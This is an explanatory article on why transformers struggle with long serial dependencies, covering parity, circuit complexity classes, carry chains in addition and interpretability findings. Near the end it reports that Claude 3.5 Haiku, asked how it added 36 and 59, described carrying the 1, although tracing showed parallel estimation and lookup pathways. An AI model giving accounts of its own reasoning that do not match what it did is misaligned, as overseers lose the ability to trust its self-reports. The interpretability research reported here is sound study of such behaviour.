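# Long serial dependencies and the reliability of transformers: parity, carries, multi-hop recall, state tracking and agents

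## What a serial dependency is, and why a transformer has a fixed number of steps

A serial dependency is a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before it. In long division, for example, each digit of the answer depends on the remainder left by the previous digit. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models, takes in its whole input at once and passes it through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Computer scientists have therefore asked which tasks need more successive steps than a transformer has, and what happens when a model is given one. The tasks they have studied range from deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones to the work of agents, which are language models that plan and carry out long series of actions.

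Some of the answers are theorems about what a network of a given depth can compute, and others come from training and testing models. The two kinds of answer conflict often enough that it helps to know exactly what each one covers.

### From tokens to a forward pass

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and mixes in information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) describes two main parts of each layer. The first is attention. For every position, the layer compares that position's vector with the vectors at other positions, weights each by how well they match, and adds in a weighted average of their content. Position $i$ receives $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}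 v_j$, where $v_j$ is the content at position $j$ and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to one. The condition $j \le i$ is a mask, used in text-generating models, that lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The second part is a small network that processes each position's vector separately.

Each layer after the first takes the previous layer's output as its input. The model uses the top layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. This run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one output token. The number of layers is the model's depth.

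Within a layer, no position depends on another position's output, so parallel hardware can compute them all at the same time. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, presented this as an advantage over the older recurrent layer, which reads tokens one after another and carries a memory forward. A recurrent layer needs about 1,000 sequential steps to process a text of 1,000 tokens, while an attention layer needs only the same small number of steps that it needs for ten tokens.

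A transformer's layers must run one after another, because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed number of layers dictates a fixed sequential depth for each forward pass. A longer input therefore increases the total work but adds hardly any sequential steps. The few it does add come from averaging over more tokens, which means adding up more numbers. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts the rounds of addition this takes even with unlimited hardware. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds one more round per layer. These rounds only finish a sum and don't give the model an extra layer in which to act on the result.

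What this means for a chain of updates is easiest to see from an argument by Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. Suppose a model has to keep track of some state $s$ that changes with every new input $x$:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

To compute $s_t$, a layer needs $s_{t-1}$ among its inputs, which come only from the layer below. Each new state must therefore be computed at least one layer above the previous one, so the model can make at most about as many updates as it has layers.

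The need to pass information up through the layers can cause errors well before a model runs out of layers. Mozer and colleagues give the example of Fred, who takes a day off, gets out a fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about footwear, Gemini 2.5 Flash assumed Fred was at a river bank, but when asked next whether he would find an ATM there, it said this was highly likely. Lepori and colleagues examined a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and found that the vector for "bank" was still ambiguous in the shallow layers and clearly represented a river bank only in the deep ones. The shallow layers that process later words can't use that result. Newer models make this mistake much less often, but information still flows only upward within a forward pass. The usual fix is to write the intermediate result as a token, so that the next forward pass can read it at the bottom layer.

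### A shell game in ten lines

Three cups stand in a row, with a ball under one of them.

1. The ball is under the left cup.
2. Swap the left and middle cups.
3. Swap the middle and right cups.
4. Swap the left and middle cups.
5. Swap the middle and right cups.
6. Swap the left and right cups.
7. Swap the left and middle cups.
8. Swap the left and right cups.
9. Swap the middle and right cups.
10. Where is the ball?

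The ball goes to the middle, then to the right, and stays there through line 4. It returns to the middle, stays there through line 6, and then goes left, right and back to the middle, which is the answer.

Lines 4 and 6 don't matter, but you can't tell that from those lines alone. Without line 3, line 4 would move the ball, which would then end up on the left. A player who follows the game in order needs to know where the ball was just before a line to know what that line does to it. This is an example of state tracking, which means working out the current condition of something after a sequence of updates.

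If the only way to play were line by line, a transformer with six layers would be lost by line 8. But some chains have a shorter route. Take a simpler job, adding 3, 5, 2, 7, 1, 6, 4 and 8. One at a time, that is seven additions in a row. With four people to share the work, it takes three rounds:

- Round one adds neighbouring pairs and gives 8, 9, 7 and 12.
- Round two adds those in pairs and gives 17 and 19.
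- Round three gives 36.

There are still seven additions, but the longest chain of additions that must wait for one another is shorter. The reduction grows as the list gets longer. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 10 rounds, and adding a million takes 20. This works because the sum is the same however the numbers are grouped.

The same method works for the cups. Together, lines 2 and 3 move the left cup to the right, the middle cup to the left and the right cup to the middle, and a player can work this out without knowing where the ball is. So four players can each merge two swaps into one combined move, two players can merge those, and one player can merge the last two in a third round to get the effect of the whole game. The players don't need line 1 until after that round.

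Transformers can in principle exploit this. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that they can solve a range of basic computational tasks with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that about $\log n$ layers are both necessary and sufficient for a family of problems that includes games like this one, on inputs up to length $n$. They also point to trained models that learned to collapse a run of updates into one step. The climbing-state argument therefore applies only to models that update the state one input at a time, and a trained model may have learned a method that takes fewer steps.

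Not every chain can be shortened this way. Three cups can stand in only six orders, so a small table can record what a sequence of swaps does from any starting order. When the state is a computer's entire memory, such a table would be impossibly large. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled independently, so extra solvers speed up the work, but in a hard one each blank depends on the others. The paper calls the first kind of problem "wide" and the second "deep". A thousand easy puzzles may require as much total computation as one hard puzzle without needing a long chain of steps. The paper's formal example is Rule 110, a row of cells that changes step by step according to eight simple rules. There is no efficient parallel shortcut for predicting a cell's value many steps later,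 unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

Liu and colleagues use the term "inherently serial" only for problems like that one, where no rearrangement helps. A problem can have a serial dependency without being inherently serial. The shell game, for example, has one as written, but a clever player can shorten it.

### Circuits: measuring how many steps a problem needs

Theorists use Boolean circuits to study how far a chain of dependent steps can be shortened. A circuit passes bits (zeros and ones) through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips a single bit. The circuit has no loops. Its size is the number of gates it contains, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which must act one after another.

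A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length. All of the classes below allow polynomial size, meaning the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. They differ in how fast depth may grow and in which gates they permit.

**AC0** is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at a depth that stays fixed as the input grows, where each AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. For example, a single OR gate can compute in one step whether any of a million bits is 1.

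**TC0** keeps the constant depth and adds gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on. The standard one is the majority gate, which tests whether at least half are. These gates make it possible to count, and therefore to sort and to multiply whole numbers. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) notes that researchers in the field often think of TC0 as the "efficiently parallelizable" problems. TC0 matters most here because a forward pass, under realistic limits on numerical precision, provably cannot compute anything outside it.

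**NC1** allows each gate at most two inputs, but lets depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. For example, an AND gate can check whether two bits are both 1. To check whether eight bits are all 1, a circuit can apply AND gates to pairs of bits, then to pairs of results, until one result is left. This takes three levels, like the sum of eight numbers above. The shell game is also in NC1, however many swaps it has, because swaps can be combined in pairs too.

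Everything in AC0 is also in TC0, and everything in TC0 is also in NC1. TC0 is strictly larger than AC0, because proofs from the 1980s showed that no AC0 family can decide majority. Nobody has proved that NC1 is strictly larger than TC0. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) calls this separation widely believed and a fundamental open problem. It is not among the dozens of theory problems in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results by an OpenAI model as of October 2026. The three-cup game is in TC0, but the five-cup game is outside it if TC0 and NC1 are in fact different.

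The bound implies that no transformer of fixed depth can solve a problem outside TC0 in one forward pass. It does not establish whether a transformer can solve a given problem inside TC0, and transformers with fixed numerical precision provably cannot solve some of these problems.

### Expressible, learnable, length-general

A task is expressible if some setting of the model's weights solves it, even if training would never find that setting. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), for example, an architecture solves a state-tracking problem only if a single model gives the correct output for every possible sequence of updates. A task is learnable if ordinary training finds weights that solve it. Length generalization means the trained model also solves inputs longer than any in its training data.

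In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson tested learnability and length generalization separately on 19 tasks. For learnability, they trained a four-layer transformer from scratch at input sizes from 8 to 256, with up to 65,536 training examples. For length generalization, they trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, trying 27 combinations of model size and position encoding (how a model represents each token's position). They counted a task as solved at 90% accuracy, adjusted for guessing on most tasks.

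Three of their tasks show how the properties come apart:

- Majority passed everything. The small transformers learned it and kept solving it at eight times the training length.
- Checking that brackets balance, with nesting at most four deep, was learnable at every size. A model trained on short strings, however, mostly failed on long ones.
- Deciding whether a graph contains a given edge lies in AC0, so circuit depth is no obstacle. Training failed on it anyway. When Altabaa and colleagues gave the model feedback on every edge, and not only on the final answer, it learned the task.

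Membership in TC0 was a poor predictor of which tasks the small transformers would learn. It marks 17 of the 19 tasks as easy, but the transformers learned only 8 of those. They failed, as predicted, on the two it marks as hard, both of which involve finding a path through a graph. Altabaa and colleagues found the same pattern across the seven theories they compared, with predictions of failure proving much more accurate than predictions of success. This is roughly what one would expect, because a proof that a transformer can express a task usually consists of hand-constructed weights, and nothing in particular leads training to those weights.

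A prediction that a transformer will fail can be right for the wrong reason. Parity, the odd-or-even task, is in TC0, yet the small transformers could not fit their training data, which points to a problem with training rather than depth. Multi-digit addition is in AC0, the smallest of the three classes, so something other than the circuit bound has to explain why models get long sums wrong. Some accounts blur this distinction. Yuan and colleagues, for example, list multi-digit addition among the things that constant-depth transformers cannot compute.

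Another gap between the theorems and real models concerns input length. The theorems have to cover inputs of every length because, as Strobl and colleagues point out, fixing a maximum length makes every problem finite, and the distinctions between many classes vanish. At one fixed length, a large enough network can store a table of answers. For the shell game with eight swaps, the table has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ rows for each starting position, which is small, but with thirty swaps it has about 206 trillion.

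So if a task is outside TC0, a given transformer must fail on some input, but the theorem doesn't give the length at which failures begin. That length could be very large, since 20 layers that each did one round of pairing would cover a million swaps, more than fits in many models' input. It could also be very small, because Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a pairing solution exists but, as Mozer and colleagues stress, not that training finds it. A 20-layer model that had learned only to follow the ball one swap per layer could track it through at most 20 swaps.

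The number of serial steps needed also depends on the input. Liu and colleagues caution that their hardness results describe the general case, and that a parallel method may handle most instances that come up in practice. For example, if the description of a game with a thousand swaps ends with "the ball is now under the left cup", a model can find the ball with one lookup.

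## Parity: deciding whether the number of ones is odd

Parity is one of the simplest state-tracking problems, because the state is a single bit that flips at every 1 and stays the same at every 0. Fixed-depth transformers can provably compute it, but ordinary training usually fails to produce one that does.

### One string, three methods

Take the string 10110101, which has five ones.

A running scan reads the bits from left to right and tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its eight successive updates give odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even, even, odd. Mozer and colleagues' argument implies that a transformer working this way would use at least one layer per update.

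Combining the bits in a tree of pairs takes only three rounds, as it did for the sum of eight numbers. Two bits combine to 1 if they differ and to 0 if they match. The pairs 10, 11, 01 and 01 give 1, 0, 1 and 1. Pairing those results gives 1 and 0, which combine to 1, so the count is odd.

The third method counts the ones, regardless of their order, and tests whether the count is odd. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a network from 1986 that does this with two layers of threshold gates. The first-layer gates test whether the count is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 8. For this string, they output 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The second layer alternately adds and subtracts these values: 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 1. An even count would give 0. A longer string needs more gates but still only two layers, so parity is in TC0.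 The circuit bound therefore does not rule out a transformer computing parity in one forward pass.

Without threshold gates, a two-layer circuit can compute parity only by brute force, with one AND gate for every input that has an odd number of ones and an OR gate over all of them. That takes 128 AND gates for eight bits, and the number doubles with each extra bit. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that even with more layers, a circuit can't compute parity if its depth is fixed and its size is polynomial, so parity is outside AC0. Their proof fixes some of the input bits. A single 1 determines the output of an OR gate, and a single 0 determines the output of an AND gate. A careful choice of fixed bits therefore determines so much of the circuit that its output no longer depends on most of the remaining bits, whereas parity depends on all of them.

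### How much one bit can matter

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, applied the idea of fixing bits to transformers. Each transformer layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Hahn first considered "hard" attention, a simplification in which each head attends only to the highest-scoring position. For any such transformer, one can fix a small share of the bits, say a tenth, so that the heads attend to them. The output then depends on at most $c$ of the remaining bits, where $c$ does not grow with the length of the string. If the string is long enough, at least one of the remaining bits has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the transformer's answer, so the transformer is wrong on one of the two strings.

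Real transformers use "soft" attention, which averages over many positions. For these models, Hahn proved the weaker result that changing one input symbol changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by the length $n$, where the constant depends on the weights. Similar vectors lead to similar probabilities, so as strings grow, the model's predictions for odd and even strings become almost identical. A recurrent network avoids this problem because one changed bit can flip its state however long the string is.

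The soft-attention result limits how confident a transformer can be, but not how often it is right. Chiang and Cholak exploited the difference by writing down the weights of a two-layer transformer that recognises parity at every length:

1. In the first layer, one head attends equally to all positions. This gives it $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of ones.
2. The small network at each position $i$ compares $i/n$ with $k/n$. It outputs a nonzero value only at position $k$.
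3. The position encoding includes a number that alternates between +1 and −1. Two heads in the second layer use it, one favouring odd positions and the other even ones. The difference between them is positive if position $k$ is odd and negative if it is even.

When $n$ is even (it counts the bits plus one special token), the final score is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

for any positive constant $c$. The transformer answers "odd" when $s$ is positive. For a string of 99 bits, the probability it gives to "odd" is never above 0.50005, even when the string is odd. Chiang and Cholak ran it on strings of up to 1,000 bits and it got every one right.

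The construction is consistent with both of Hahn's results. It is always correct, but its confidence approaches zero as the string gets longer, as the soft-attention result requires. The hard-attention result doesn't apply, because the first layer has to average over the whole string. In principle, layer normalization can fix the low confidence. This step in a transformer rescales each vector to a standard size, which can turn a tiny difference into a large one. But real implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and with that constant Hahn's limit applies again on long strings.

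Chiang and Cholak then trained a transformer with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encoding, but neither it nor any of their many variations learned parity. To see why their own solution was hard to find, they varied only its weight responsible for $k/n$. The model's error rose and fell so rapidly that training could hardly have recovered the right value. If the string has 500 ones, making that weight 0.2% too large changes the count to 501, which has the opposite parity.

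### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

Was that just an awkward set of weights? Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that any transformer computing parity on long strings has to be about as fragile. Their argument rests on average sensitivity, which is the average number of bits in a random string that would change the answer if flipped:

$$as_n(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\#\{i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\}\big]$$

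Here $x$ is a random string of $n$ bits and $x^{\oplus i}$ is the same string with bit $i$ flipped. Flipping any bit changes the output of parity, so its average sensitivity is $n$. The average sensitivity of majority grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, because a flip changes the output only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. On 101 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 101 and majority of about 8. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1 at any length.

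Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the model's error, which is like walking downhill in a landscape where each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the error. A minimum is sharp if a small move away from it raises the error a lot. Hahn and Rofin took a transformer that outputs +1 or −1, nudged its weights in a random direction and measured the average squared change in its output. For very long strings, even as the nudges become tiny, this change is at least about

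$$\frac{as_n(f)}{n},$$

less a term that is negligible in wide networks. For parity this ratio is 1 at every length. For majority it falls towards zero, so the theorem requires no sharpness.

Transformers have trouble learning parity because each bit has only a weak influence on their output. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so a transformer with bounded weights must use layer normalization to magnify the tiny difference that one bit makes, and the magnification must grow with the length of the string. A small change to the weights disrupts this magnification and removes most of the sensitivity to single bits. The weight settings that compute parity therefore occupy a very small part of the parameter space, and training tends to end in flatter regions of the loss landscape.

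Hahn and Rofin checked this by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for majority it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. At 25 bits, the error dropped suddenly just as sharpness jumped. Hahn and Rofin kept only the runs that succeeded. Their measurements show that parity solutions are sharp and that training sometimes finds them on short strings. The theorem doesn't determine how often training finds them, because it describes the loss landscape and not the path that training takes through it.

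Unlike the circuit classes, sensitivity explains why parity is hard for transformers to learn even though it can be built from two nested majority votes, which they learn easily on their own. The number of ones is odd exactly when, for most of the ones, the count up to and including that one is more than half the total. In 10110101, which has five ones, this holds for the third, fourth and fifth, which are a majority. With four ones it would hold for only two, which is not a majority. Each vote contributes a sensitivity of about $\sqrt{n}$, and nesting them multiplies the two to give $n$. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies other tasks whose sensitivity grows in proportion to length, including multiplication and finding a median.

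### Seven theories against nineteen tasks

Altabaa and colleagues compared sensitivity with six theories of what transformers can express. They derived each theory's predictions for their 19 tasks, proving new results where the literature had gaps, and checked the predictions against three experiments. Two experiments tested the small transformers described earlier on inputs of the training length and on longer ones, and the third tested pretrained language models. The table gives each theory's prediction for parity and how many of its predictions matched the results.

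| Theory | How it treats a transformer | Parity | Same length | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head picks one earlier position | Hard | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | Each head picks one position anywhere | Hard | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | Heads can average over all positions | Easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | A program that moves information only by counting earlier positions | Hard | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
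| MPC (massively parallel computation) | Machines with small memories that exchange messages in rounds | Easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) | Only a little information can pass from the earlier part of the input to the later part | Easy | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | A task is hard to learn if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to length | Hard | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

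The theories differ on parity because they leave different things out. Star-free languages can describe the order of events but not whether a count is odd or even. C-RASP can compare counts but can't test whether they are odd either. Parity is easy for BAPO because one bit is enough to summarise everything read so far.

Parity was hard in all three experiments. The most telling result is for strings of only eight bits. There are 256 such strings, so a table with 256 rows would solve the task. Altabaa and colleagues trained the model for eight passes over 65,536 examples, in which each string appeared about 256 times. Across five runs, its accuracy on those same examples ranged from 49.7% to 59.1%, where guessing gives 50%.

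A failure to fit 256 strings suggests an optimization problem, and Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the real mechanism. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because Hahn and Rofin's theorem is about very long strings and doesn't by itself predict difficulty at eight bits. Some of Altabaa and colleagues' runs also fitted much longer strings with a different position encoding, so the training recipe probably accounts for part of the failure.

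Two variants of parity suggest that sensitivity isn't the only reason the task is hard to learn. In one, the answer is the parity of two or three bits at fixed, hidden positions. The small transformers could learn this, but for inputs of 64 bits or more, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each length. In the other, the input specifies the two or three positions, and Altabaa and colleagues found the task unlearnable. Average sensitivity is low in both variants, so the kind of sharp minima that Hahn and Rofin describe can't explain these failures.

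In the matrix for same-length inputs, the seven theories make 40 predictions that a task is hard, 34 of them correct, and 83 that a task is easy, 47 of them correct. Part of this gap arises because the small transformers failed 11 of the 19 tasks, so always predicting failure would have been more accurate than TC0 or MPC. Still, that rule would be right only 11 times in 19, well below 34 in 40, so the "hard" predictions are informative. C-RASP matched the results best, but it wrongly predicted failure on simple lookups because it cannot find a position by its content.

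For the pretrained models, always predicting failure would have been more accurate than any of the seven theories. Altabaa and colleagues tested five models, released between 2024 and March 2026, on inputs of up to 128 bits or symbols, with reasoning switched off so that the models could not write out intermediate steps. Each prompt explained the task and gave three solved examples. At the largest input size, the models solved only two of 17 tasks, which were checking whether every bit is 1 and checking whether a graph contains a given edge. They failed even on majority, which the small transformers had learned easily. Their failure on parity is therefore weak evidence about the transformer architecture, since something about their training or the way they read the input also interferes. When GPT-5 could reason first, it solved most of the tasks at the largest size, including parity. It did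 not solve bracket matching, binary addition or one retrieval task.

### Training on the intermediate steps

Training can also fail because the feedback gives almost no indication of how to improve. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies a version of the task in which the answer is the parity of $k$ bits out of $d$, and the model must discover which $k$. With 32 bits out of 64, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible subsets. Any two different subsets give the same answer on exactly half of all strings, so a nearly correct guess at the subset does no better than a completely wrong one. The gradient, which training uses to adjust each weight, is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct, and a little noise can hide the difference.

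Kim and Suzuki proved that, under worst-case noise of this kind, training on final answers alone takes many steps to beat guessing. The data still contain enough information to identify the subset, since Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, can recover it from a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$. The difficulty of training on final answers may also explain why the small transformers struggled to find two or three hidden positions in long strings, though Altabaa and colleagues did not test that explanation.

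Parity becomes easier to learn when the training data include intermediate answers. Kim and Suzuki arranged the $k$ relevant bits in a tree of pairs, like the one for 10110101, and gave the model the correct value at every node. The model then only has to find which two earlier values each node combines. The right pair gives the node's correct value in every example, while a wrong pair usually does so in about half, so the gradient clearly favors the right pair. With somewhat more than $d^2$ examples, the model can learn the whole tree in a single update.

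That result relies on teacher forcing, which means the model receives the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own attempts. Without it, early mistakes corrupt every later step. Kim and Suzuki also proved that the model can learn from its own steps if a filter blanks out later steps until the earlier ones carry useful information. Learning this way takes $\log_2 k$ updates, or five for 32 bits.

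An experiment tested the idea on 100,000 strings of 64 bits. A model trained only on final answers never rose above chance, and extra layers didn't help. Another model had labels for the intermediate steps but built on its own attempts without a filter. It got better at those steps but still failed on the final answer. The model solved the task with either teacher forcing or the filter.

These results apply to a very simplified transformer. It has one layer, its attention depends only on position, and the function that combines two bits is built in, so it only has to learn which values to combine. Producing the training labels also requires knowing the hidden subset. The parity of the whole string involves no hidden subset, and *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer trained on correct intermediate steps learns that version too.

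Sharpness also nearly disappears when a model writes down the running parity after every bit. Each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays small however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way and found that sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits, ten times the longest strings in their single-pass experiments.

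## Carry chains in addition and multiplication

Changing any one input bit flips the parity of a string, and changing one digit in an addition problem can change every digit of the sum, because a carry can travel through all the columns. Unlike parity, however, addition is in AC0, which means that long carries are not a barrier in principle.

### How a carry travels

In 99,999 + 1, the ones column gives 9 + 1 = 10, so you write 0 and carry 1. The tens column then gives 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, so you write 0 and carry 1 again. The same thing happens in the next three columns, and the last carry becomes the leading digit of the answer, 100,000.

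The numbers in 45,454 + 54,546 look less special, but the carry travels just as far:

- Ones: 4 + 6 = 10. Write 0, carry 1.
- Tens: 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. Write 0, carry 1.
- Hundreds: 4 + 5 + 1 = 10. Write 0, carry 1.
- Thousands: 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. Write 0, carry 1.
- Ten-thousands: 4 + 5 + 1 = 10. Write 0, and the carry becomes a sixth digit.

The answer is 100,000 again. If the second number ended in 5, the ones column would give 9, nothing would carry, and the answer would be 99,999. Worked in this order, the sum has a serial dependency as long as the numbers.

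### Working out all the carries at once

Designers of computer chips have long used a faster method, called carry-lookahead. It gives each column one of three labels:

- The column generates a carry if its two digits add up to 10 or more.
- It passes a carry on if they add up to exactly 9.
- It stops a carry if they add up to 8 or less.

A label depends only on the two digits in its own column, so a circuit can work out all the labels at the same time. In 45,454 + 54,546, the ones column generates a carry and the other four pass it on. A column receives a carry if some column to its right generates one and every column in between passes it on. Let $g_j$ be true if column $j$ generates a carry and $p_j$ if it passes one on, counting columns from the right. Then the carry into column $i$ is

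$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i} \left( g_j \wedge p_{j+1} \wedge \dots \wedge p_{i-1} \right),$$

where $\wedge$ means AND and $\bigvee$ means an OR over all the columns to the right. One layer of AND gates and one layer of OR gates compute every carry, and a small circuit in each column then adds the carry to the two digits. Five columns need 15 of these AND terms and a thousand columns need 500,500. That is polynomial growth in size with no growth in depth, which puts the addition of two numbers in AC0.

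The carry into a column depends only on the nearest column to its right whose digits do not add up to 9. If those digits add up to 10 or more, the carry is 1, and otherwise it is 0. This form of the rule suits attention because a head can find the nearest earlier position with a given property, at least in the idealised version where a head picks a single position.

Yuan and colleagues expect errors for a different reason. They treat addition as a function that stays constant over most inputs and jumps wherever a column's total reaches 10. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so they should give many exact answers and a few badly wrong ones near the jumps. Yuan and colleagues also argue that the error compounds with each successive carry. This second argument applies to a network that computes the carries one after another, but not to one that uses carry-lookahead.

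Long carry chains are also rare. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 generate a carry, 45 stop one and only 10 pass one on. With random digits, a new carry crosses four more columns about once in 10,000 times. A model trained on random sums could therefore get nearly all of them right without learning to handle long chains.

Multiplication takes more than AC0. Long multiplication of two $n$-digit numbers produces $n^2$ products of single digits, and a column can contain as many as $n$ of them. Threshold gates can count, so they can total all the columns and resolve the carries at a fixed depth, which puts multiplication in TC0. It can't be in AC0, because a circuit that multiplies can also compute parity. Take the string 10110101 from the parity example, read it as a decimal number and multiply it by a row of ones:

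$$10110101 \times 11111111 = 112334454432211$$

The middle digit, 5, is the number of ones in the string. For longer strings, inserting zeros between the bits keeps the column sums from overlapping, and the same trick works in binary.

### Which digit comes first

People add from right to left, but a language model normally writes its answer from left to right. The sum 45,454 + 54,546 is 100,000, but 45,454 + 54,545 is 99,999, so the first digit can depend on the last digits. A model that writes the leading digit first must therefore resolve the whole carry chain before writing anything.

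*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee et al., 2023) proposed reversing the answer so that the lowest digit comes first. Each new digit then depends only on the two digits in its column and the carry from the previous column. The model doesn't have to write the carry down, because it can work it out from the digit it has just written. In the tens column of 45,454 + 54,546, for example, the digits add up to 9 but the answer has a 0, so a carry must have come in and another must go out. Each new forward pass can therefore recover the intermediate state from the part of the answer already written.

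Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers and 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits. They balanced the training data so that sums with zero, one, two and three carries were about equally common. When the answer's digits were in the usual order, accuracy levelled off just above 85%, even with 10,000 examples. When the digits were reversed, the model went from failing to adding almost perfectly somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. Some of the gap may come from a marker symbol at each end of the reversed examples, which the ordinary ones lacked.

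Reversing the answer's digits made three-digit addition easy to learn, but the model did not learn a rule it could apply to any column. When Lee and colleagues removed every 5 from the ones position in the training data, the reversed model was right on only 66% of the sums with a 5 in that position. Their models also did badly on numbers longer than those in training, and even on a length in the middle of the training range that the data skipped. Switching to reversed answers could lower accuracy for models that had already learned ordinary text.

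Models don't learn addition in the order of the schoolbook method either. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), models learned addition with and without worked steps in their training data. The steps cut training from about 60,000 iterations to 10,000 in one format and 1,000 in a more detailed one. The models didn't master the digits from lowest to highest in either format, though they would have if each column's carry had to be right before the next column could be. With the detailed format, they learned the leading digit first and the other three at nearly the same time.

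### Looking one column ahead

Pretrained models that write the leading digit first get most short sums right, so they must anticipate carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) concluded that these models look only one column ahead. In 147 + 255, a model writing the hundreds digit would use the tens column, where 4 + 5 = 9, but not the ones column, which determines whether the tens column produces a carry. It would therefore have too little information to choose reliably between 3 and 4.

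Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on sums of three-digit numbers. Mistral and Gemma write one digit per token. A simple classifier trained on their internal vectors from the step that produces the hundreds digit recovered the ones digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, and the tens digit notably more often. As predicted, both models had trouble with the hundreds digit when the tens column added up to 9, whether or not a carry arrived from the ones column. They did well on carries that started in the tens column.

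Llama-3 writes three digits per token, so Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit addition problems, which take two tokens to answer. Its accuracy dropped sharply on the last digit of the first token when the carry into that digit started two columns away.

Adding more numbers makes a short lookahead less useful, because carries can be larger than 1. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens column adds up to 28. It carries 2 or 3 depending on the ones column, so the leading digit could be 8 or 9. The sum is 901. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that one-column lookahead should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time with two numbers and 87.8% with four. The accuracy of Mistral and Gemma followed the predicted decline fairly closely, but fell somewhat below it with eight or more numbers.

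The match is less close than it looks because the 97.4% figure treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum, occurring 10% of the time, and a model that guessed whenever two digits summed to 9 would get about 95% right. Gemma scored 97.1% when given no worked example and 98.0% when given one, while Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. If the digits were random, three of these four scores are higher than strict one-column lookahead would allow. The models probably picked up some information about the next column beyond that, though not reliably. Baeumel and colleagues did not test larger models, which may look further ahead.

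### Parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model can also get a carry right without representing it as a carry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable approximation built from "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then tracked how the features influenced one another.

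Two pathways ran in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the answer, leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1.

The same lookup feature was active in text that did not look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to the year before the journal began. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

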